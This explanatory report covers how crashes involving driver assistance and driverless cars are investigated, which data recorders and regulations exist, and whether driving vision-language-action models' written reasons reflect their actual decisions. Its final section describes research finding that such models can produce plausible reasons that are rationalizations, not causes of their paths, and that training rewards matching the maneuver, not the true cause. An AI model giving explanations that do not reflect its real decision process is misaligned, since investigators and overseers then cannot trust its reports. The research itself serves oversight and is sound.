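Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not mention this rule. Someone with the car, its manual and a complete log could therefore misread the evidence. If the log showed a confident detection of a stopped car and no change in speed, the cruise control would appear to have malfunctioned, even though it had worked as designed.

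The rule did not apply to automatic emergency braking, which Ford said could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But that system needed the highest level of confidence, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, from the combined radar and camera data. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this kind to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car at night at highway speed.

These rules narrow the possible explanations for the San Antonio crash but cannot replace the missing record. The cruise control would have held its speed in any case. For the emergency braking, it still matters whether the sensors missed the Honda or the confidence level was too low, because the first problem would require better sensing, while the second might require only a different threshold.

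### Philadelphia: detected 0.4 seconds before impact

In Philadelphia, the module did save its data. For most of the last two seconds before impact, it logged either a moving car leaving the Ford's path or no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds before impact, it logged a stationary vehicle, the Hyundai Elantra, 49 feet away and almost straight ahead. At 0.2 seconds, the Elantra was 26 feet away. Both entries had a confidence level of 0, so the system did not request emergency braking.

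The camera system had logged no threat at any point, and the log entries for problems such as a blocked camera were normal. The NTSB therefore thought radar alone had most likely detected the Elantra. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it can produce false detections of stationary ones, for example from a bridge, so manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking when radar is the only evidence.

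When the Elantra appeared in the log with a low confidence level, the Ford was already so close that even full braking would have taken only about 7 mph off its speed before impact. The low confidence level therefore matters less than why the Elantra did not appear in the log earlier.

A stored camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, with what appears to be a person standing beside it. So the car was in the camera's view at least 0.6 seconds before it appeared in the log. Without the image, an investigator might think the Elantra had been hidden from the camera until then.

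It is less clear how the software interpreted the Elantra during that interval. The module logged "No vehicle" between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact. But the Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved out of the Ford's lane must still have been nearby, since the module had last logged it about 230 feet ahead of the Ford. "No vehicle" therefore seems to mean that the software had not identified a lead vehicle, not that it had detected nothing on the road.

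The NTSB concluded that the system had not yet detected the Elantra. But the module stored data only on the lead vehicle, so the log alone does not rule out that the software was tracking the Elantra without treating it as the lead vehicle.

The record was also too short to show when the Genesis had changed lanes, so the NTSB could not determine whether the Genesis had hidden the Elantra from the Ford until shortly before the crash. If it had, the late detection would be easier to excuse.

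The agency was more confident about the effect of speed. It concluded that the Ford Mach-E's systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe if the car had been traveling at the posted limit of 45 mph instead of 72. It based this on the Mach-E's results in existing tests with stopped cars, all run below 50 mph.

### Commands and their execution

An investigator needs a separate measurement to establish whether a car carried out a command. The Philadelphia module stored that measurement for braking but not for warnings. For emergency braking, it recorded whether the system was on, whether the brake module had disabled it, whether the system had requested deceleration, and whether the car had applied it. The system was on and not disabled, but it had not requested deceleration and the car had not braked. Investigators could therefore rule out a brake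 failure, because the brakes had never received a command.

The module stored only the last-moment request for a collision warning, with no entry for the chime or the message on the display. The gap hardly mattered in this crash, because nobody could have responded in a fifth of a second. If the request had come three seconds before impact, the gap would have been serious, because investigators could not have told from the log whether the driver ignored a warning or the car failed to give one.

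The much fuller Tempe log had a similar gap at the end. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded its alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun to carry out the plan before the safety driver took the wheel. The speed dropped from 40.5 to 39.0 mph in that time, about three times as fast as in the second before. This is consistent with the brakes starting to act but does not prove it. A precisely timed record of brake pressure could have settled the question.

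### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. According to Luu's notes on the later investigation, the car stopped and then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

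Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. According to Cruise's summary, the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. The summary attributes the car's own collision with her to the Nissan, which had launched her into the car's path.

The critical software error came after the impact, when the car classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore began pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in that lane. Cruise did not consider the mapping error a leading cause, but correct location data would have made the maneuver less necessary.

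Carrier Management (2024) lists Exponent's findings slightly differently, reporting that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The first finding is probably compatible with Cruise's statement that the car had tracked her accurately, because the statement appears to describe the time before the Nissan threw her into the car's path, and the finding the time after. A finding that a car "detected the pedestrian" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when it did so.

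A misclassification in San Francisco triggered a harmful response, whereas the one in Tempe had kept the car from responding. The San Francisco car pulled over as its software had commanded, so a log of its movements would show a stop followed by a slow move forward, with no sign of anything broken. To explain the move, an investigator would need both the entry that classified the collision as a side impact and the rule that linked a side impact to pulling over.

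The rule deserves as much scrutiny as the classification, because the software had been tracking a pedestrian close to the car just before the collision and then failed to locate her. A rule that kept the car still until the software located her might have prevented the dragging, even with the impact misclassified. Cruise said it had updated the software to address the underlying problems and filed a recall in November 2023, but its summary does not describe the changes.

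### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with officials after the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, had learned that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

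They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". They assumed that officials would ask about the dragging, and they did not raise it themselves in their first meetings with regulators. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. As a result, what each audience learned varied a good deal.

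| Audience | What it saw or heard, according to the Quinn Emanuel report |
| --- | --- |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise played or tried to play the full video, without mentioning the dragging. The DMV said it had seen only part of the event and had learned of the dragging from another agency. |
| NHTSA | Cruise played or tried to play the full video, without mentioning the dragging, and sent a copy within hours. |
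| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Cruise employees said that these agencies saw the full video without connection problems and discussed the dragging. |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise employees said that it had declined an offer to see the full video. |
| News media | Reporters saw a version that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise never told them about the dragging. |

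Cruise's staff did not yet know about the dragging when the company issued its first press statement, but the company did not correct the statement after they found out. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to the leadership's fixation on mistaken early media reports that the Cruise car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. Cruise corrected those reports accurately but left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on October 24, 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. It could not conclusively determine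 which video Cruise had shown the DMV, so its account of that meeting depends largely on what Cruise's employees remembered and what they wrote at the time.

An official who saw the full video clearly would have seen the car move forward with the woman underneath, but could not have learned from it that the software had classed the collision as a side impact or misjudged which lane the car was in. Those facts had to come from Cruise's data. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot follow the software's decisions step by step as they can for Tempe.

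## Who holds the data and what the law requires

Investigators can use data about what a car's software did only if the car or its maker recorded it and it survives until somebody looks for it. They must also be able to read the data, and whoever holds it must hand it over.

An investigator who receives nothing often cannot tell which condition failed. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victim's family that it did not have the main file of Autopilot data from the car. The car had recorded the file and sent it to Tesla moments after the crash, but Tesla's answer made it sound as if the recording had failed.

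### How data goes missing

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio crash was empty because it failed to record. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but the NTSB pointed out that the hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so at least part of the electrical system still worked.

Some of the best evidence from that crash was the record of alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Investigators had it only because the car was in a Ford telematics program, which wirelessly collected data from a limited number of randomly selected vehicles. Without that record, they would have had only the five seconds of gaze data that made the driver seem more attentive than he was.

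Stored data can also be lost in the weeks after a crash. Insurers often write off badly damaged cars, and a car's computers may go with the wreck. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to have their insurer hold the car until they know what happened.

Other data survives, but investigators cannot read it. The NTSB could not download data from the airbag module in the 1999 Honda in San Antonio because the module was too old. A Honda technician tried to retrieve the car's past fault codes instead, but could not because the transmission was stuck in a driving gear. Newer cars pose a different problem because their makers encrypt the data.

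In Cruise's first meetings with regulators, its staff failed to disclose that the car had dragged a woman. Companies other than carmakers can also hold the data. The Ford driver in San Antonio had a second phone with an internet-based number that belonged to Google. The NTSB subpoenaed the records several times, but by March 2026 Google had provided none.

### Ford could read the data but did not know about the crashes

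The NTSB removed the driver-monitoring and BlueCruise modules from both Fords but could not read them without Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier. The NTSB wrote that without this support, neither its staff nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. They would have had to rely on the drivers' accounts.

Even with Ford's help, investigators could not retrieve data from the San Antonio car's infotainment module that might have shown how much charge the battery had left. This would have been useful because the driver was looking for a charging station. Ford said no commercially available hardware could access the data at the time.

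Ford also learned of both crashes late. It learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days afterward, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. The NTSB told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened. The NTSB had learned of that crash when a state police officer asked whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

About two seconds after the Philadelphia crash, the car's automatic crash notification system started an emergency call, which went through after several attempts and about seven minutes. The car also sent Ford data about this call, but those data did not include whether BlueCruise was active. Ford's other telematics programs sent data about automation, but not whether the airbags had deployed. Neither set of data was enough for Ford to identify a crash that happened with BlueCruise active.

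### Key Largo: the file that Tesla said it did not have

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

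Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. The plaintiffs in the case, Benavides v. Tesla, wanted what Tesla calls a snapshot, a package of data that the Autopilot computer compiles after a crash. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video, which overlays the camera images with what the software detected and planned. This is close to the perception record that was missing in San Antonio.

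According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla produced the forward camera footage and some diagnostic logs but said it could not find a snapshot. It said its servers file each snapshot package under an identifier for the Autopilot computer, then unpack it and file the contents under an identifier for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the package.

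The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot that fall and also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the car's copy of the data was nearly lost. The car automatically marked its copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, as is standard for Teslas. About two months later, the police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted.

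The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that he had. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, sometimes including software updates, that put the stored snapshot at risk.

In 2024 Tesla proposed turning the computer back on to check its contents. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly opposed this. He worked on a forensic copy of the contents instead and found the snapshot data within minutes. Preserving the data on a car's computer may therefore start with leaving the computer off until someone has copied its memory.

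The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

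### What the recovered file showed

According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the augmented video shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. It also shows the software planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued in court papers that other log data would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

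Each side thought the video helped its case. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such helpful evidence.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different failures. An attentive person may also see a hazard before the software detects it. In Tempe, an officer on a test drive could see a person with a bicycle from much farther away than the distance at which the software first detected the victim. McGee's time to react depends on when the end of the road became visible, and the distances in the video do not show when that was.

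In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) stated that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which prevents the cruise control from braking. Tesla said the car had warned him of this with one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. If a log showed only that the cruise control had not braked, a reader could blame the software for something the driver had caused.

### The verdict and the appeal

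In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla argued in its motion that the evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant and had turned the jury against the company. The plaintiffs had presented that evidence to support punitive damages. The judge then ruled that it had no bearing on those damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla also pointed out that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed the data was neither deleted nor corrupted.

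Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. The coalition objects to the size of the punitive damages and to any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending on July 9.

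No one can know how much the data dispute affected the verdict, since jurors may have cared more about Autopilot's design. But if the snapshot was as helpful to Tesla as Smith said, the company had a strong reason to find it in 2023. Because it didn't, the plaintiffs could argue that Tesla had concealed it.

### The Dutch decoding of Tesla's logs

The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory that examines evidence in criminal cases, announced in October 2021 that it had decoded the driving logs in Tesla cars. It had reverse-engineered the files to assess them without relying on Tesla. The logs included speed, steering angle, accelerator position, brake use and Autopilot operation, and some of the data went back more than a year.

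The institute found that Tesla had given Dutch authorities only some of the logged signals in response to earlier requests. Tesla had supplied what investigators asked for, but investigators cannot request signals they do not know exist. A public list of what each car records would solve much of this problem without requiring cars to record anything new.

Outside decoding is unreliable because a software update can block it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data if a crash like the one in Key Largo happened today. Tesla may have good reasons for the tighter controls, since they also keep out thieves and tamperers, but independent investigators still need an authorized way to read the data.

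### Crashes that the makers never hear about

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order (Standing General Order 2021-01), a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, so the number of reports depends heavily on how it learns of crashes.

From July 2021 through December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 level 2 crashes, or about 85 percent of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford submitted 35 reports. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its crashes through telematics, while Ford's reports list telematics as the source only twice. In one of those two cases, the report's description indicates that the driver had told Ford.

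These totals are therefore weak evidence of which maker's cars are safer. Nine makers reported fewer than ten crashes each, although more than half of the 2023 models from nine major makers other than Tesla had lane centering, which turns cruise control into a level 2 system. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

Tesla's telematics have gaps too. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it reported that Tesla did not know of every Autopilot crash, even among severe ones. The car needs a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to send its data. Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive restraint, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

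A missed crash report delays investigators. Until someone learns that automation was involved, nobody has a reason to protect the car's computers, and the wreck may be sold for parts. In April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new level 2 cars notify their makers of every crash that meets the reporting criteria (recommendation H-26-2; NTSB, 2026).

### What US rules require

The federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, applies only to cars that have a recorder. It does not require carmakers to install one, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of 2021 models could record such data. For the seconds before a crash, the recorder must store the car's speed, the throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on. It must also store the change in speed during the crash, the driver's seat belt status, and the timing of the front airbags.

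The latest amendment took legal effect in January 2025 and introduces the 20-second recording, at ten readings per second, from 2028. It adds nothing about automation. In San Antonio, a recorder that met the new standard would have shown 20 seconds of nearly constant speed with no braking, but not whether BlueCruise was on.

Part 563 does better on the other conditions. The data must remain retrievable after specified crash tests, and the maker must ensure that a tool for reading it is sold commercially. That is why police could read the Fords' airbag modules themselves. No comparable requirement applied to the modules that held the automation data.

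Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court's permission to access it, except in cases such as federal safety investigations. The act covers the recorder in the car but not the manufacturer's servers, where Tesla had its copy of the Key Largo snapshot.

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but does not require them to record data. According to the NTSB, a crash involving a level 2 system within the order's 30-second window must be reported if it killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or led to a tow. A separate part of the order covers automated driving systems.

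Companies once had one day to report the most serious of these crashes. Since June 16, 2025, they have had five days to report any of them. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, so Ford met it for the San Antonio crash even though its report reached NHTSA two weeks afterward. A report filed on time will still contain little if the car recorded little.

### UN, European and Chinese rules

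UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function in which the car drives itself in its lane on certain roads. It requires a DSSAD, which makes an entry whenever one of a list of events occurs. The events include:

- the system switching on or off
- a request for the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency maneuver
- a maneuver to bring the car to a safe stop
- a detected collision
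- a severe failure of the system or the car

Each entry has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list. For a switch-off, the reason might be that the driver used the off button, turned the wheel or pressed a pedal. This would have shown whether the driver or the software made each mode change, which the San Antonio data left unclear.

A DSSAD's timestamps are precise only to the second, though the entries must still show which of two events came first if both have the same timestamp. In a crash like Tempe, a DSSAD could show that the safety driver took the wheel before the impact, but not that she did so only 0.02 seconds before. An investigator would need a faster recorder to see that the handover came too late to make much difference.

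The regulation leaves the required storage period to national and regional law. A note in the text suggests room for 2,500 entries, which is about six months of use. The data must survive a severe crash and be readable through a standard interface, so access to the DSSAD's data, as with the US event data recorder, does not depend on the manufacturer's willingness to help. A 2026 UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general rather than this one function.

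The European Union also requires event data recorders in new cars. According to the NTSB, the recorders must record the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems, including emergency braking, cruise control and automatic steering. The rule does not mention partial automation, but the NTSB believes it in effect captures level 2 information.

China's national standard GB 44497, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a recorder for automated driving. It covers how the recorder records, stores and outputs data, along with its security and ability to survive a crash. The standard applies to automated driving, so it would not have settled the questions about the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, where a driver was supervising an assistance system.

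### Nine years of NTSB requests

The NTSB began asking for automation data after the Williston crash. In 2017 it issued three connected recommendations:

- **H-17-37** asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash, including control status and the frequency and duration of control actions.
- **H-17-39** asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to have the data readily available at least to NTSB investigators and NHTSA.
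- **H-17-40** asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format, and to require makers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with the systems on.

NHTSA could not apply the benchmark until the department had defined it. By 2020, the NTSB had classified the department's and NHTSA's responses to all three recommendations as unacceptable. The crash-reporting order of 2021 met part of H-17-40, but it does not require makers to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports.

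In 2022, NHTSA proposed the longer recording time for event data recorders. The NTSB unsuccessfully urged it to add automation data as well. The government's fall 2024 regulatory agenda included a first step toward such a rule, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

On March 31, 2026, the NTSB closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with H-26-3. This asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that all new cars capable of level 2 driving record, at a minimum:

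- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, and whether it refused to activate
- alerts to the driver
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane departure prevention, lane centering, the partial automation itself and any other systems deemed necessary

The new request is easier to carry out than the old ones because it specifies the data instead of requiring another department to define it first, and because it uses an existing rule. If NHTSA put these elements under Part 563's current provisions on crash survival and retrieval tools, police could read them without the maker's help.

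H-26-3 is also narrower than the 2017 text in some respects. The 2017 text specified the frequency and duration of control actions, which would help show whether the driver or the software was steering. H-26-3 does not name these or the objects the software detected, even though the missing object data was the largest gap in San Antonio. It also covers only level 2 cars, so it would not apply to a driverless car like the one in San Francisco.

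### Reasons for going slower

The first objection to recording more data is that each added element takes memory, and the module must finish writing before its reserve power runs out. NHTSA has also tended to avoid mandates where automakers already act voluntarily. In 2019 it withdrew a proposal to require event data recorders in all new cars because nearly all already had one.

That reasoning is weaker for automation data. Makers do record it voluntarily, but the records can vary greatly even between cars of the same model, as they did with the two Fords. A few entries for mode changes and alerts would need little memory. Camera images and object lists would need far more, so the cost argument is strongest against requiring this perception record, which H-26-3 leaves out.

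Privacy is a more serious concern for data that leaves the car. Ford's continuous program transmits the car's location, and its driver-monitoring module stores a photograph of the driver's face after a crash. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, though owners can later opt out and keep the system. A record stored in the car that shows only whether automation was on reveals much less about a person, and the privacy act already protects data in the event data recorder.

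Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The Standing General Order lets them claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. When the Washington Post sued for withheld details in 2025, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its technology performed.

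A competitor could learn something from such details. That is a reason to limit publication, but not to record less or withhold data from investigators. The minimum H-17-39 asked for was access for the NTSB and NHTSA, which already handle confidential material.

NHTSA said its 2025 changes to the reporting order were meant to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. The agency also dropped its planned rule on automation data that year, but the NTSB does not give a reason.

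### Whether any rule requires the reasons for a decision

The United States does not require vehicles to record the reasons for automated driving decisions. The NTSB states that there are no requirements to record any parameters of how partial or advanced automation operates. The table compares the data elements required by Part 563, those required by UN Regulation 157, and those that H-26-3 would add.

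| What an investigator wants to know | Part 563 | UN Regulation 157 (DSSAD) | H-26-3, if NHTSA adopts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and braking before the crash | Yes | No | Already in Part 563 |
| Whether the automation was on | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the driver overrode it | No | Yes | Not named |
| Alerts to the driver | No | Takeover requests | Yes |
| Objects the software detected | No | No | Not named |
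| Why the software chose its path | No | No | Not named |

Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a record of the software's reasoning, because its entries include a "reason for the occurrence". But the reasons are fixed categories for why control passed between the car and the driver, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. If a car asked its driver to take over because of an unplanned event, the DSSAD would record that category, but not what the software had detected on the road or why it had kept driving until then.

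## What a reasoning trace is and how a driving model produces one

Unlike a DSSAD, some newer driving software can compose a reason for each situation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 generated that sentence in an experiment that Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

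Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images, can produce text, and outputs a driving path. It generates a sentence before the path, which makes the sentence a reasoning trace. How much an investigator can learn from the trace depends on how the model gets from the text to the path.

### From camera images to a path

A driving VLA's input, *x*, consists of recent camera frames, the car's recent motion, and instructions such as "turn left". The model first generates text, *c*, and then a path, *a*, which is a series of points for the car to follow over the next few seconds.

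Manalu and colleagues write the first step as p(c|x), the probability of a particular text given the inputs, and the second as p(a|c,x), the probability of a particular path given the text and the inputs. The model usually draws its output at random according to these probabilities, so the same frames can produce a different sentence on a second run.

The second expression includes x, so the path can depend directly on the images, bypassing the text. A model could write "I slow because of the bicycle" and then slow down because of a parked van. If the path depended on the text alone, the expression would be p(a|c), and anyone who had the text would have everything that went into the path.

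*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter kind of model, in which each reasoning step depends only on the one before it and the path depends only on the last step. If someone changed "lane keeping" to "turn right" in that model's text, the car would have to turn right. The paper points out that in a model with a bypass, the text can agree with the images and the path at every step and still be a rationalization.

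Designers have good reason to leave the bypass open, because "nudge right" does not specify how far, and a path generator without access to the images would have to guess where the truck was. Even a truthful sentence of this kind would explain why the car moved right, but not why it left too little room.

### Alpamayo: a sentence, then a separate path generator

The original version, which Nvidia describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), uses two seconds of images from two front cameras. Its language model turns the inputs into tokens, the small units of data it processes, then writes the text one token at a time. The text is usually one sentence that names a maneuver and its cause, though some of Nvidia's examples are three sentences long.

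A separate path generator starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into acceleration and curvature values, which define a path for about the next six seconds.

The path generator reads the intermediate results that the language model stored while processing the whole sequence, not only the finished sentence. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* that these include results for the images, the car's motion and the prompt as well as the text, and that the path generator can use all of them at every layer of the network.

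Kim and colleagues also used 100 driving clips to estimate how much each part of Alpamayo 1.5's language model contributes to the text and to the path. In the late layers, the text depended mainly on the processing of words, while the path depended on the processing of images, motion and words. When they removed the parts that mattered least for the text, the model still wrote its reasons but its paths got worse. A sensible sentence in a log is therefore weak evidence that path generation was working properly.

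Writing the reasoning text takes most of the computing time. On Nvidia's hardware, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, and 70 of those went into writing about 40 tokens of text. A version that wrote no text took 29 milliseconds.

### AutoVLA: text and movement in one sequence

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate path generator by adding 2,048 tokens to a language model's vocabulary, each of which stands for half a second of movement. The model writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with ten movement tokens, which make up a five-second path.

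This design links the text to the path more directly than the other two, because the model chooses each movement token with the reasoning immediately before it. But the images come earlier in the same sequence, so the model can still use them directly.

An AutoVLA trace has four parts: a description of the scene, the critical objects, what those objects are likely to do, and the decision. For the imagined crash, these might be a city street at dusk, the cyclist beside the van, a prediction that the cyclist will cross, and a decision to brake.

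Full reasoning takes too long for a real emergency. The model took an average of 10.5 seconds per path, and a car at 35 mph travels about 540 feet in that time. AutoVLA therefore also has a fast mode, which takes about 1.1 seconds and replaces the reasoning with a fixed phrase indicating that none is needed. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to avoid long reasoning in simple scenes, which cut its average running time by two-thirds.

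A model that misses a hazard may classify the scene as simple, so the log could contain only the fixed phrase in the crashes where investigators would most need a reason. The phrase would still suggest that the model had handled the scene as routine. Nvidia suggests reasoning only in critical or ambiguous scenes as future work for Alpamayo, which would leave the same gap in the log.

Running the reasoning and the path generation at different rates can also save time, and *AutoMoT* (2026) makes this possible within one model. If the text updates less often than the path, the latest sentence in a log may describe a scene that has already changed, so an investigator would need separate timestamps for the text and the path.

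### ORION: a planner that never receives the text

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Xiaomi EV, part of the company that made the SU7 in the Anhui crash. Its language model answers questions about the scene, the critical objects and the right action, then produces one special planning token.

The planner receives that token as an embedding, a list of numbers that nobody can read as a sentence. The language model forms the embedding from the images, the driving history, the question and its own answers, so the text can influence the path, but only as one of the inputs to the embedding. An investigator with the full transcript would still not have the embedding itself.

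The instructions Fu and colleagues used to create training text include a sample answer. It begins "Slow down and right lane change", explains that this is needed to overtake a car ahead, and gives that car's coordinates. An investigator could match the coordinates to an entry in the perception record, whereas a description such as "the stopped truck" could refer to any of several vehicles.

ORION also drove fairly well when trained without questions about the scene or the reasons for actions, scoring 74.1 in a simulated driving test, compared with 77.7 for the full model.

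In some other models, the text is even less connected to the path. According to Manalu and colleagues, OmniDrive's planner does not use the reasoning, and Impromptu fills in a fixed template instead of writing a reason specific to the scene.

### Where the models learned to give reasons

All three models generate their reasons before acting, but they were trained on reasons written by someone who already knew the action.

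For Alpamayo, people and AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled recorded driving. They first looked at the two seconds before a decision and listed possible causes. They then used the next six seconds to establish what the car did, and wrote a reason linking the causes to that action. Nvidia chose this order because the reasons in earlier datasets sometimes cited events that happened after the decision. The labelers still had to infer the driver's reason, since the recordings do not contain it.

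The other two teams gave their labeling models the answer more directly. Zhou and colleagues had a larger AI model write the explanations and gave it the true action as a hint. People checked 3,000 of the results and judged 88.8 percent correct. Fu and colleagues told their labeling model what the car would do next and asked it to analyze why.

This kind of training teaches a model to write a reason that fits an action. It may also lead the model to describe future events in the present tense. In one of Nvidia's examples, two pedestrians are about to leave the car's path, and Alpamayo writes, "After they clear the path, the ego vehicle accelerates" ("ego" means the car itself). This is a forecast, but an investigator who found it in a crash file could read it as an observation that the pedestrians had already gone.

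Nvidia found that training the model to imitate such labels was not enough, because the model could cite causes that were not in the scene or contradict its own path. It added a training stage that rewards the model when the maneuver described in the text matches the path. This reward does not depend on the stated cause, so text attributing a stop to a red light would get the same reward as text attributing it to a cyclist. Another AI model grades the stated cause by comparing it with the labeler's text, not by finding out what changed the path.

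The software version also matters. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not gone through this extra stage, while Alpamayo 1.5 had.

### Texts that resemble a reasoning trace

An investigator may come across several other kinds of text that look much like a trace but are evidence of different things.

| Text | How it arises | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning trace | The driving model generates it before the path | What the model wrote before it chose the path |
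| Structured decision log | The software records values that it uses, as Uber's did in Tempe | What one part of the software passed to the next |
| Caption written afterwards | A person or an AI model describes recorded images | How the scene looks to an observer |
| Explanation for passengers | A display or voice informs the riders | What the riders were told |
| Message to remote staff | The car asks for help | What the car asked, and when |

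The Tempe log is stronger evidence than a trace would be, because Uber's software used the class "bicycle" to predict the woman's path, while the same word in a trace might not have affected that prediction. A trace can look like a log when it ends with a maneuver from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yield", as in the traces Foutter and colleagues use. The fixed vocabulary makes the text easier to search and compare, but the model can still act without using the text.

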